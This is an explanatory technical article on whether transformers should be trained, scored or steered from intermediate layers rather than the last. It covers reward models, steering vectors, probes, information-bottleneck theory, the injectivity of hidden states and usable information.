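# Training and Steering Transformers from Intermediate Layers Instead of the Last

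## What a hidden state is and how it can supply a training signal

A transformer is a neural network that passes text fragments through a stack of similarly built layers. Most large language models are decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right and predict what comes next. After each layer, the network has one vector of numbers per fragment, called a hidden state. People use hidden states to score answers, train other models and change what a model writes, and they have to choose a layer for each use. Reward models, which score answers during training, nearly always use the last layer. Some researchers argue that a somewhat earlier layer would work better, because the last layers reshape the state for next-word prediction and so lose or obscure information that can still be read from earlier layers.

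### From tokens to hidden states

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model has $L$ layers, and the text has $T$ tokens. The hidden state at position $t$ after layer $l$, written $h_t^{(l)}$, contains $d$ numbers, and $d$ is called the width. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 48 layers, a width of 1,600 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

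The model first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which has one row of $d$ numbers for every vocabulary entry. That row is $h_t^{(0)}$. (Older models add a code for the token's position at this point, and many newer ones supply position inside the attention computation instead.) Every layer then applies an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the vector already there:

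$$\tilde h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(h_1^{(l-1)},\dots,h_t^{(l-1)}\big), \qquad h_t^{(l)} = \tilde h_t^{(l)} + \mathrm{FF}^{(l)}\big(\tilde h_t^{(l)}\big)$$

The attention block moves information between positions, using several heads that run in parallel. For position $t$, a head computes a query vector from the state at $t$ and a key vector from the state at every position up to and including $t$. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and normalises the results into weights that sum to one. The head then averages the states at those positions using the weights, multiplies the average by a learned matrix and adds the result to the state at $t$. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the state by a matrix that typically expands it to about four times the width, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies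 by a second matrix to get back to $d$ numbers.

Each block first rescales its input, a step called layer normalisation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this order as the consistent practice in modern models. The original transformer normalised after each addition (Xiao and Zhu, 2023, *Introduction to Transformers*), so its hidden state is not a plain sum.

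With normalisation placed before the blocks, it is. The hidden state at any depth equals the embedding plus everything the layers so far have written, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They worked with toy models of at most two layers, but the sum follows from the architecture and holds at any size. One consequence matters for everything about the choice of layer. For any layer $l$ below the top,

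$$h_t^{(L)} = h_t^{(l)} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} \big(a_t^{(k)} + f_t^{(k)}\big)$$

where $a_t^{(k)}$ and $f_t^{(k)}$ are the outputs of layer $k$'s attention and feed-forward blocks. The final hidden state is the intermediate one plus later additions. A later layer can erase something only by writing its negative into the stream, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

To get a prediction, the model normalises the final hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields one score, or logit, per vocabulary entry. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, so that they become probabilities:

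$$p(\,\cdot \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_t^{(L)})\big)$$

Pretraining lowers the next-token loss, $-\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$, averaged over positions. The final hidden state has no attention block above it, so during pretraining it is used only for the prediction at its own position. Every lower state also affects later positions through attention.

### Four uses of a hidden state

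- A head reads the state and returns a score. (This kind of head is a small output layer and has nothing to do with attention heads.) A reward model, for instance, turns the state at the end of an answer into a single number. The default is the last layer.
- A loss acts on the state, and training changes the weights that produced it. The next-token loss is the everyday case, so the default is again the last layer. As an exception, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, apply a reinforcement-learning loss at layer 6 of the 36 layers in Qwen3-4B, a small open model.
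- Another model imitates the state. A small student model might learn to produce vectors close to those of a large teacher on the same text. The commonest form of this practice, called distillation, compares the two models' output probabilities, which come from the last layer. Designers who match hidden states directly have to choose a layer in each model.
- A steering vector changes the state while the model runs. Adding the difference between the states for a prompt about love and a prompt about hate should make the text warmer. There is no standard layer; practitioners usually try a range and keep the one that works best.

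Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so it is not training in the strict sense, but it raises the same question about where in the network a useful signal sits. A head on layer $l$ uses only the computation in layers 1 to $l$, and a loss there sends no gradient to the layers above, since their weights had no part in computing $h^{(l)}$. A vector added at layer $l$ can influence only what the layers above compute. Even before considering what information each layer contains, this makes the top layers attractive for attaching a head but unattractive for adding a steering vector.

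In imitation, the teacher and student usually differ in width, so a common approach is to learn a matrix $P$ that maps the student's state into the teacher's space, with a loss such as $\lVert P\,h_t^{\text{student},(m)} - h_t^{\text{teacher},(l)}\rVert^2$. The layer numbers $m$ and $l$ need not be equal, and when the networks differ in depth, their layers often cannot be matched exactly.

### The standard reward model

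Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a model learns to predict which they prefer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the typical construction: take a pretrained language model, remove the unembedding, and put a linear map to a single number in its place. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ that together end at position $T$, the reward is

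$$r(x,y) = w^\top h_T^{(L)} + b$$

with a learned vector $w$ of $d$ numbers and a learned constant $b$. The construction is current practice. *CRISP* (2026), a project on judging cultural propriety, builds its reward models this way on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and trains the new head and the whole backbone together.

The training target comes from the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns this into $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss for a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the human choice:

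$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Only the difference between the rewards counts, which means that the constant $b$ cancels and plays no part in this training.

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) quotes an existing reward model's scores for two answers to a question about what mitochondria do. The first answer calls them the powerhouses of the cell, and the second, which is longer, says they help to synthesise polypeptides. The model scored the first 1.23 and the second −0.92. The difference of 2.15 corresponds to a 90% probability that a person prefers the first answer, and to a loss of about 0.11. Equal scores would have given a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69.

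The gradient of the loss with respect to the chosen answer's final hidden state is $-(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,w$, where $\Delta$ is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. The gradient for the rejected answer is the same with the sign reversed. The factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ is about 0.10 in the mitochondria example and 0.50 for a pair with equal rewards, so training gives more weight to pairs that the model scores closely or ranks wrongly. The backbone's entire training signal from a comparison enters through these two final hidden states, along the single direction $w$, and propagates back through the earlier layers.

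Some scorers take their signal from after the last hidden state. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an early verifier for school mathematics whose head had only two parameters, a gain and a bias, applied to the logits after the unembedding. A language model acting as a judge writes its verdict in words, so its judgement also passes through the last layer and the projection onto the vocabulary.

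### Steering vectors

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced the version of steering with one pair of prompts, such as love against hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) replaced the single pair with a dataset of pairs. For $N$ pairs of texts, one showing a behaviour and the other not, the steering vector at layer $l$ is the average difference between their hidden states, and the intervention adds a multiple of it:

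$$v^{(l)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_{i,+}^{(l)} - h_{i,-}^{(l)}\big), \qquad h_t^{(l)} \leftarrow h_t^{(l)} + \alpha\, v^{(l)}$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards the behaviour and a negative one away from it.

Searching for a good layer takes a lot of computation. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce this search, which in full covers 22 layers at five strengths each, or 110 steered runs for every behaviour and model. People tend to choose layers around the middle or a little above. To steer three character traits, *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and layer 16 or 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds its vector at layer 40 because half the network then remains to act on the change. Adding the same vector after the last layer would, apart from the final normalisation, shift the logits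 by the fixed amount $\alpha W_U v$, favouring the same words at every step regardless of context.

### Probes and the logit lens

Most of the evidence about what each layer contains comes from two tools. The first is the probe, a small classifier or regressor that researchers train on hidden states while keeping the backbone frozen. A linear probe for $k$ categories computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W_c\,h_t^{(l)})$, where $W_c$ is a $k \times d$ matrix. Its accuracy on new examples indicates how easily a simple classifier can extract the property. Huo and colleagues probe reward models for six qualities of an answer, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. They use the last layer's state at the end token, which is also the reward head's input. A linear probe and a reward head are the same kind of object, but a probe only measures, while reward training usually changes the backbone too.

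A powerful probe may learn the task itself from its training examples instead of finding the answer in the hidden state. One safeguard is to train a second probe on randomised labels and compare the results. Ferrando and colleagues also stress that an accurate probe shows only a correlation. The model may never use the information it holds, so showing that it does requires an intervention such as steering.

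The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, needs no training at all. It applies the model's own unembedding to an intermediate state:

$$p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_t^{(l)})\big)$$

The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped all the layers above $l$. Tan and colleagues build their training loss on this idea, without the normalisation, and treat the distribution at layer $l$ as a policy in its own right. The logit lens assumes that intermediate layers represent words in roughly the form the unembedding is trained to decode, which is not always true. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and trains a small correction for each layer to fix this. Information that the logit lens does not reveal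 at some layer may therefore still be there in another form.

### Layer and position are separate choices

A hidden state is identified by its layer and its token position, and a method has to specify both. Reward models use the end token because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last one can draw on the complete answer. The state must also come from a layer above 0. At layer 0 it is just the end token's embedding, which is the same for every answer apart from any position code, so a reward head there could not separate good answers from bad ones.

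"Intermediate supervision" can refer to layers or to positions in the text, so the large literature on positions is easy to confuse with the one on layers. An outcome reward model predicts at every token whether the final answer will be correct. A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning at the end of that step. Both take signals from the middle of the text, but the example code for both in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* selects the last layer's hidden states. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) objects that standard reward models discard their output at every token but the final one, and adds loss terms that pull each earlier score towards the final score, without changing the architecture or moving the head. None of this work addresses whether a lower layer would give a better signal, although the two ideas could be combined.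 The clearest terms are "intermediate layer" for depth in the network and "intermediate token" or "intermediate step" for a place in the text.

Steering requires choosing token positions both for computing the vector and for adding it. Hundia and colleagues compare three ways of computing it for free-form answers: averaging over all the tokens of the answer, taking only the last one, or taking the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to write. The original method from 2023 added the vector at the first token position, while *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* adds it at every position after the prompt. Two experiments that both steer "at layer 16" may therefore do quite different things.

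## The information-bottleneck argument and whether the last layer loses information

The claim that the last layer is a bottleneck comes from information theory, which defines "losing information" exactly, so part of the case for intermediate layers can be checked by proof before looking at any reward model.

### Mutual information and the bottleneck objective

Mutual information measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For variables $X$ and $Y$ with joint distribution $p(x,y)$,

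$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

Here $H(Y)$, the entropy, is the uncertainty about $Y$ before seeing $X$, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty after seeing it. Both are measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. If half of a set of answers are good and half are bad, the label "good or bad" has an entropy of 1 bit. A hidden state that determines the label has 1 bit of information about it, an unrelated state has 0, and a state that always makes one of the two labels 90% likely has about 0.53.

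Mutual information does not depend on how much computation it takes to extract the information. Any invertible transformation leaves it unchanged, so a text and a copy encrypted with a fixed key have the same mutual information with every label.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, used this quantity to define a good summary. Earlier compression theory needed someone to specify in advance which errors matter. They let a second variable $Y$ decide that instead. If the words are what matters in a speech recording, for example, a transcript keeps them and takes up far fewer bits than the audio. Their method looks for a summary $\tilde X$ of $X$ that minimises

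$$I(\tilde X;X) - \beta\, I(\tilde X;Y)$$

The first term penalises all information the summary keeps about the input, and the second rewards information that helps predict the target. At $\beta = 0$ the best summary maps every input to a single point, and as $\beta$ grows the summary becomes more detailed.

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed viewing each layer of a neural network as a summary of this kind. They argued that hidden layers must compress the input for the network to generalise to new examples. They acknowledged that the raw input contains more information about the target than any hidden layer does, but argued that its complexity makes it hard to learn from with limited data.

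### The dispute over compression

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) examined whether networks compress their inputs during training. They trained small networks with up to seven hidden layers, narrowing from 12 neurons to 2, on a yes-or-no rule with 4,096 possible inputs. The neurons used tanh, a function that flattens out at −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, they sorted each neuron's output into 30 equal bins and treated outputs in the same bin as identical. The layers first gained information about the label, then lost information about the input for most of training. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that this compression largely explained why the networks did not overfit. They attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a small sample of the data.

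Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result with the original code and then replaced tanh with ReLU, a function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers. They explain this with a model with one hidden neuron. As the neuron's weight grows, tanh pushes nearly every output close to −1 or 1, so almost all outputs land in two bins and the estimate of mutual information falls to about 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so the estimate keeps rising. They also found compression in networks trained on the full dataset at every step, where there is no sampling randomness, and found networks that generalised well without compressing. *Information Bottleneck* (2021), which analyses small networks exactly, quotes a response on the review site OpenReview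 saying that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". It also notes that Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi (2020) saw no compression phase in infinitely wide networks, for which the computation is feasible.

These networks are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same hidden state, and better estimation does not remove the difficulty this causes. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) shows that with smooth activation functions such as tanh, the mutual information between input and layer is infinite for continuous inputs. With a finite set of inputs, different inputs almost always get different states, however close together, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the input whatever the weights are. In the 2017 experiment that is 12 bits throughout training, so the published curve,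 which rises and falls, cannot be measuring mutual information. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the binned estimate measures clustering instead, because more inputs of the same class share a bin as training draws them together. When they added a little random noise to every neuron, mutual information became finite and meaningful, and in some cases it did fall as the clusters tightened.

Later results are mixed. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found compression without saturating functions like tanh, but only compression of the last layer was associated with better generalisation. *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023) cites a 2021 review by Geiger that considers the absence of compression more likely, and work by Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen that finds compression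 consistently only in the output layer. These last-layer results may not carry over to language models, because the output layer of a small classifier has only a few neurons, while a language model's final hidden state has thousands of numbers. A finding by Saxe and colleagues seems more relevant to language models. In a task where only some inputs mattered, the hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant ones, even though their total information about the input could keep rising.

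### The argument in four premises

A language model's training target $Y$ is the next token. A supervisor usually cares about something else, such as whether an answer is correct or harmful. Call that label $Z$. If the upper layers keep what predicts $Y$ and drop the rest, and $Z$ belongs to the rest, then a reward head on the last layer gets a poor signal. Set out in full, the argument for intermediate layers has four premises:

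1. The last layers reshape the hidden state for next-token prediction.
2. This loses information that a supervisor needs, or makes it harder to read.
3. Upper-intermediate layers, from about half to nine-tenths of the network's depth, still hold that information in readable form.
4. A signal taken from those layers therefore trains or steers a model better.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) make a case much like the first three premises in *Layer by Layer*. They say the last layer is prone to become "overly specialized to the pretraining objective", while intermediate layers balance keeping enough information with discarding noise. They read the states of already trained models on 32 text-embedding tasks and found that the best layer was often around the middle of the network. Premise 4 goes further, since a layer that is good to read from may not be a good place to train or steer.

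Their own measure of compression also fits rather poorly with the idea of a bottleneck at the top. It is an entropy computed from the geometry of the hidden states, and it is low when a few directions account for most of the variation. In models that predict the next token, it dips in the middle of the network, near the layers that give the best embeddings. Like the binned estimates, it does not measure the mutual information between a state and a label.

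Premise 2 contains two different claims, joined by "or". Mutual information can test only the claim that information is lost, because it does not depend on how hard the information is to read.

### Why depth cannot add information

Write $S^{(l)} = (h_1^{(l)},\dots,h_T^{(l)})$ for the hidden states of all $T$ tokens after layer $l$. Each layer computes a fixed function of the states below it, $S^{(l+1)} = F_{l+1}(S^{(l)})$. The chain rule for mutual information gives two ways to expand what both layers together reveal about a label $Z$:

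$$I(Z;S^{(l)}) + I(Z;S^{(l+1)}\mid S^{(l)}) \;=\; I(Z;S^{(l+1)}) + I(Z;S^{(l)}\mid S^{(l+1)})$$

The second term on the left is zero, because $S^{(l)}$ already determines $S^{(l+1)}$. The second term on the right cannot be negative. It follows that $I(Z;S^{(l)}) \ge I(Z;S^{(l+1)})$, and repeating the step for every layer gives

$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;S^{(0)}) \ge I(Z;S^{(1)}) \ge \dots \ge I(Z;S^{(L)})$$

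where $X$ is the text. The equality at the start holds as long as every token has its own embedding, since the embeddings in order then spell out the text. This is the data-processing inequality. It applies to any label, including ones that have nothing to do with the training target. The residual stream is no exception: it carries the old state upwards, but the new sum is still a function of the states below.

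So information about $Z$ can only fall or stay level with depth. If more information meant a better signal, the best layer would be the embedding layer, where the model has not yet computed anything. The inequality cannot explain why a middle layer would be best, because it allows layer 20 to be worse than layer 5 just as it allows the last layer to be worse than layer 20.

In *The Layer Mystery of VLA*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) took three frozen vision-language models, attached a module that outputs robot actions to each layer in turn, and measured how often the simulated robot succeeded. On the LIBERO benchmark, the best layer was 3 of 28 for one model, 15 of 28 for another and 31 of 36 for the third. They also estimated the mutual information between each layer and the correct action, using a trained scoring network that gives a lower bound. True mutual information cannot increase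 with depth, but the estimate did not fall steadily and instead closely followed the robot's success rate. Presumably it reflected both how much information each layer contained and how well the scoring network could extract it.

Liu and colleagues state that each layer holds strictly less information than the one before it, but deterministic layers guarantee only that it holds no more. They also prove that a set of layers together holds exactly as much information as its shallowest layer.

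### A single token's state can gain information

The inequality applies to the states of all the tokens together, but a standard reward head reads only the last token's vector, $h_T^{(L)}$. The derivation fails for this single vector because $h_T^{(l+1)}$ depends on the layer-$l$ states at every position, so $h_T^{(l)}$ alone does not determine it.

Take two equally likely reviews, "very good ." and "not good .", and let $Z$ be whether the review is positive. At layer 0 the three states together have 1 bit of information about $Z$, but the full stop's state has none, since it is the same in both reviews. If an attention head then copies information from the first word to the full stop, that one state can have the whole bit at layer 1. It can never exceed what the text contains:

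$$I(Z;h_T^{(l)}) \le I(Z;S^{(l)}) \le I(Z;X)$$

The inequality allows the information at the last position to rise and then fall, as long as it stays below that ceiling. The middle layers might collect evidence about the whole answer there, and the top layers might overwrite it with a prediction of the next word. So premise 2 could still be literally true for a single vector.

### Distinct prompts give distinct states

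*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, October 2025) rules this out, at least in exact arithmetic. It proves that in a standard decoder-only transformer, different prompts almost surely give different final hidden states at the last token. A function is injective if it never maps two inputs to the same output.

For two prompts $s$ and $s'$, let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last token's final hidden state when the model has weights $\theta$, and consider the squared distance

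$$D(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$$

The usual components of a transformer are real-analytic in the weights, meaning that a power series describes them around every point, so $D$ is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw of the weights hits with probability zero. We therefore only need to find one choice of weights with $D(\theta) > 0$. If the prompts differ in their last token, we can switch off the layers and give the two tokens different embeddings. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can make the last position attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ and copy its token, much as in the example of the two reviews.

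This covers a randomly initialised model, but training could in principle move the weights to a point where two prompts collide. The proof therefore also covers the update $\theta \mapsto \theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)$. Outside another set of measure zero, this map may stretch or bend a region of weight space but does not reduce it to zero volume, so the probability of a collision remains zero after any finite number of steps. Because the vocabulary and the maximum length are finite, there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and the result holds for all of them at once.

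Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six language models. They counted two states as a collision if the distance between them was below 0.000001, and found no collisions at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two states was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 halfway up and 0.620 at the last layer. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) finds that distances also grow with depth in other models, and attributes this to the increasing length of the vectors. After rescaling, the separation is roughly stable across layers, so the larger distances at the last layer do not mean that it separates prompts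 better.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recover prompts from hidden states, with an algorithm called SipIt that needs the states of all positions at one layer. The state at position 1 depends only on the first token, so SipIt runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the observed state. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary $\mathcal V$, this takes at most $T|\mathcal V|$ trials, and gradients help to pick likely candidates early. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's states, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the published code on GPT-2's last layer and recovered all 100 of their ten-token prompts exactly.

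The theorem counts strongly against the literal reading of premise 2. If the last vector identifies the prompt, then $I(Z;h_T^{(L)}) = I(Z;X)$ for every label $Z$. The vector that a reward model's head receives then contains everything the text reveals about the answer's quality, and no lower layer can contain more. The information could still become harder to read. The theorem does not limit how hard, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way to recover a prompt from the last vector alone to future work. A linear head can use only the part of the information that a limited reader can extract, called usable information. This part may rise or fall with depth while mutual information stays the same.

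### What finite precision leaves open

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each makes 65,536 bits. Each token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 needs 17 bits. At any length above about 3,900 tokens, some possible sequences must therefore share a vector. Most of those sequences are gibberish, however. Real text is much more predictable and needs fewer bits per token, so this count does not show that any two realistic prompts share a vector.

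The effect of coarser rounding depends on what gets rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after reducing the weights of several models to 4 bits. Von Strauss rounded the hidden states themselves in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, and saw no collisions at 8 bits but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. This comes closest to a literal loss of information there, but von Strauss attributes it to the rounding, and 4 bits is much coarser than the 16 that models commonly use. The hardest pairs of prompts also moved closer together as the context grew longer. Von Strauss also points out that the proof's guarantee about training does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates, both common in practice.

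Adding noise to hidden states tests how much of their information depends on fine detail. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, recovered 94% of GPT-2 prompts exactly from clean hidden states, and none after adding noise tailored to the model's sensitivity in each coordinate. But none of the 1,536 noise settings Bell tested both kept the model's predictions moderately accurate and gave even moderate protection against an attacker who knew the noise distribution.

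## Information that is present but hard to read, and what the last layers do to it

The last hidden state almost surely identifies the whole prompt, so the argument for intermediate layers has to rest on the other half of premise 2, that the information has become harder to read. That difficulty depends on the reader, so a measure of it has to specify which readers it covers.

### Usable information

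Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built such a measure. Choose a family $\mathcal V$ of readers, for instance all linear probes. Each reader $f$ takes a hidden state $h$ and returns a probability for every value of the label $Z$. The uncertainty left to the best reader in the family is

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Z\mid h) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log f[h](Z)\big]$$

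and $H_{\mathcal V}(Z)$ is the same quantity for readers that ignore the state and always return the same probabilities. Usable information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h\to Z) = H_{\mathcal V}(Z) - H_{\mathcal V}(Z\mid h)$$

The family $\mathcal V$ has to include readers that ignore the state, so usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. Linear probes can extract at most that much, and often extract far less.

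A probe's average loss on new examples estimates $H_{\mathcal V}(Z\mid h)$, as Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) explain in *Conditional probing*, so an ordinary probing experiment already measures usable information layer by layer. A reward head more complex than a linear one could in principle extract the label, but it may need many more labelled comparisons to learn how. In the error bound that Xu and colleagues prove for estimates from data, the error grows with the complexity of the family and shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples.

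### Two bits in two layers

Let $a$ and $b$ be independent bits, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Suppose $a$ helps predict the next token and $b$ records whether an answer is correct. An intermediate layer stores them in two coordinates, $(a, b)$. The last layer stores the single number $s = a + 0.01b$.

| $a$ | $b$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.01 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.99 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.99 |
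| −1 | −1 | −1.01 |

The four values of $s$ are all different, so the last layer still has 1 bit of mutual information about $b$. But $b$ alternates between +1 and −1 down the column, so a linear probe, which can only set a single threshold on $s$, cannot separate the two values. The best logistic probe extracts less than 0.0001 bits from the last layer, compared with a full bit from the intermediate layer.

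A cleverer reader could recover $b$ by working out $a$ from the sign of $s$, subtracting it, and taking the sign of the remainder. This always works with exact numbers. But if noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to whatever the reader sees, the remainder becomes $0.01b$ plus noise. Its sign is then right with probability $\Phi(0.01/0.1) = \Phi(0.1) \approx 0.54$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is barely better than guessing. With the same noise at the intermediate layer, the reader makes a mistake only when the noise exceeds ten standard deviations, which almost never happens. Multiplying $s$ by 100 would not help, because that multiplies the noise too.

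Real hidden states are deterministic, so the noise in the example has to stand for something else, such as rounding, other features that vary along the same direction, or errors in a reader trained on a limited number of examples. The example also involves two separate problems. Sharing a direction prevents a linear reader from recovering $b$, and a small scale makes $b$ vulnerable to noise. If the last layer stored $(a, 0.01b)$ in separate coordinates, a linear reader without noise would recover $b$ perfectly, however small its coordinate.

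Usable information can also rise with depth. Suppose the label is whether $a$ and $b$ are equal, which is given by the sign of the product $ab$. A linear probe on $(a, b)$ gets exactly 0 bits about the label. If a later feed-forward block computes $ab$ and writes it to a separate coordinate, a linear probe gets the full 1 bit. The mutual information with the label is 1 bit both before and after that block. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, which makes a message usable to anyone who reads plain language.

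A middle layer can be the best one to read because earlier layers have not yet computed the label and later layers may have made it harder to read. The data-processing inequality could not explain this. The argument for middle layers can hold only if it is about how easily the label can be read, rather than how much information about it is present. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation can have high mutual information with a label but low usable information if it encodes the label in a highly nonlinear form.

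Language models do show sharp rises in readability from one layer to the next. According to *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026), the share of questions whose answer is readable from the hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B jumps from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15, out of 32 layers. Chance is between 6% and 8%. Readability also jumps within one layer in the study's three other models, between 62% and 71% of the way up, and then stays high. However, the top layers need the answer that the model is about to give, so these results provide little evidence about information those layers do not need.

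Falls in probe accuracy are harder to interpret. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer model that Facebook's researchers trained to fill in masked words, a word's part of speech becomes harder to read in the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues tested how much of this decline is in information available from the word alone, since "table" is usually a noun in any context. They trained one probe on the word's embedding and another on the embedding together with the state at a given layer, then took the difference between their scores. The information added by context stayed readable much deeper into the network, and only the part available from the embedding decayed. A falling probe score can thus mean that later layers lose surface information but keep what earlier layers computed from context. Most of what a reward model needs, such as whether an argument is valid, has to be computed from context.

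### From a record of the context to a prediction

Premise 1 says that the last layers reshape the hidden state for next-token prediction. The classic evidence comes from Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They trained six-layer transformers on the same text with three objectives: predicting the next word, filling in masked words, and translating. They then sorted the hidden states of the 1,000 commonest tokens into 10,000 clusters at every layer, and estimated how much the cluster reveals about the input token and about the token to be predicted. (Like the binned estimates for small networks, this measures what a coarse reader can tell apart, so it is closer to usable information than to mutual information.)

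In the next-word model, information about the input token fell from layer to layer while information about the next token grew. The masked-word model first lost information about the input token, then recovered it in the top two layers because it has to output that token. The decline was much milder in the translation model, which predicts nothing directly from these states. All three models had the same architecture and depth, so the objective must determine which information the top layers lose. This strongly supports premise 1, though the models were small.

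The gradients of pretraining suggest why this happens. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, point out that every hidden state has two jobs. It contributes to the prediction at its own position, and it supplies keys and values that later positions read through attention. Write $\ell_t$ for the next-token loss at position $t$. Up to a constant, the gradient that reaches the state at layer $l$ is

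$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial h_t^{(l)}} \;\propto\; \underbrace{\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h_t^{(l)}}}_{\text{prediction}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j>t}\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial h_t^{(l)}}}_{\text{record for later positions}}$$

The second term is zero at the last layer because no attention block sits above it. One layer down, a single attention block still reads the state, and each further step down adds another. The training pressure to keep information about the context in a form that other components can use therefore weakens towards the top of the network and is zero at the last layer.

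Monea and colleagues believe that storing a record for later positions competes with predicting the next token, and they tested this by separating the two jobs. Their model inserts a placeholder after every token and makes its predictions only there. Later positions can attend to real tokens at any distance, but to placeholders only within the last 64 tokens. At five sizes from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, this lowered validation loss by 0.042 to 0.068 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Much of that gain comes from the extra computation the placeholders allow. Compared with a control model that had the same extra computation but used the placeholders for both jobs, the separated model's loss was about 0.02 nats lower at every size. The competition therefore seems real, but it raises next-token loss only modestly.

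In *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, Kim (2026) trained linear probes to name the previous token from the hidden state at each layer of an ordinary 12-layer transformer with 92 million parameters outside its vocabulary tables. The probe's loss rose from 2.16 nats at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, so the typical (geometric mean) probability it gave the right token fell from about 12% to 2%. Guessing from the current token alone gives a loss of 5.24 nats, or about 0.5%. The previous token is therefore still partly readable at layer 12, but about 60% of layer 10's improvement in loss over this baseline is gone.

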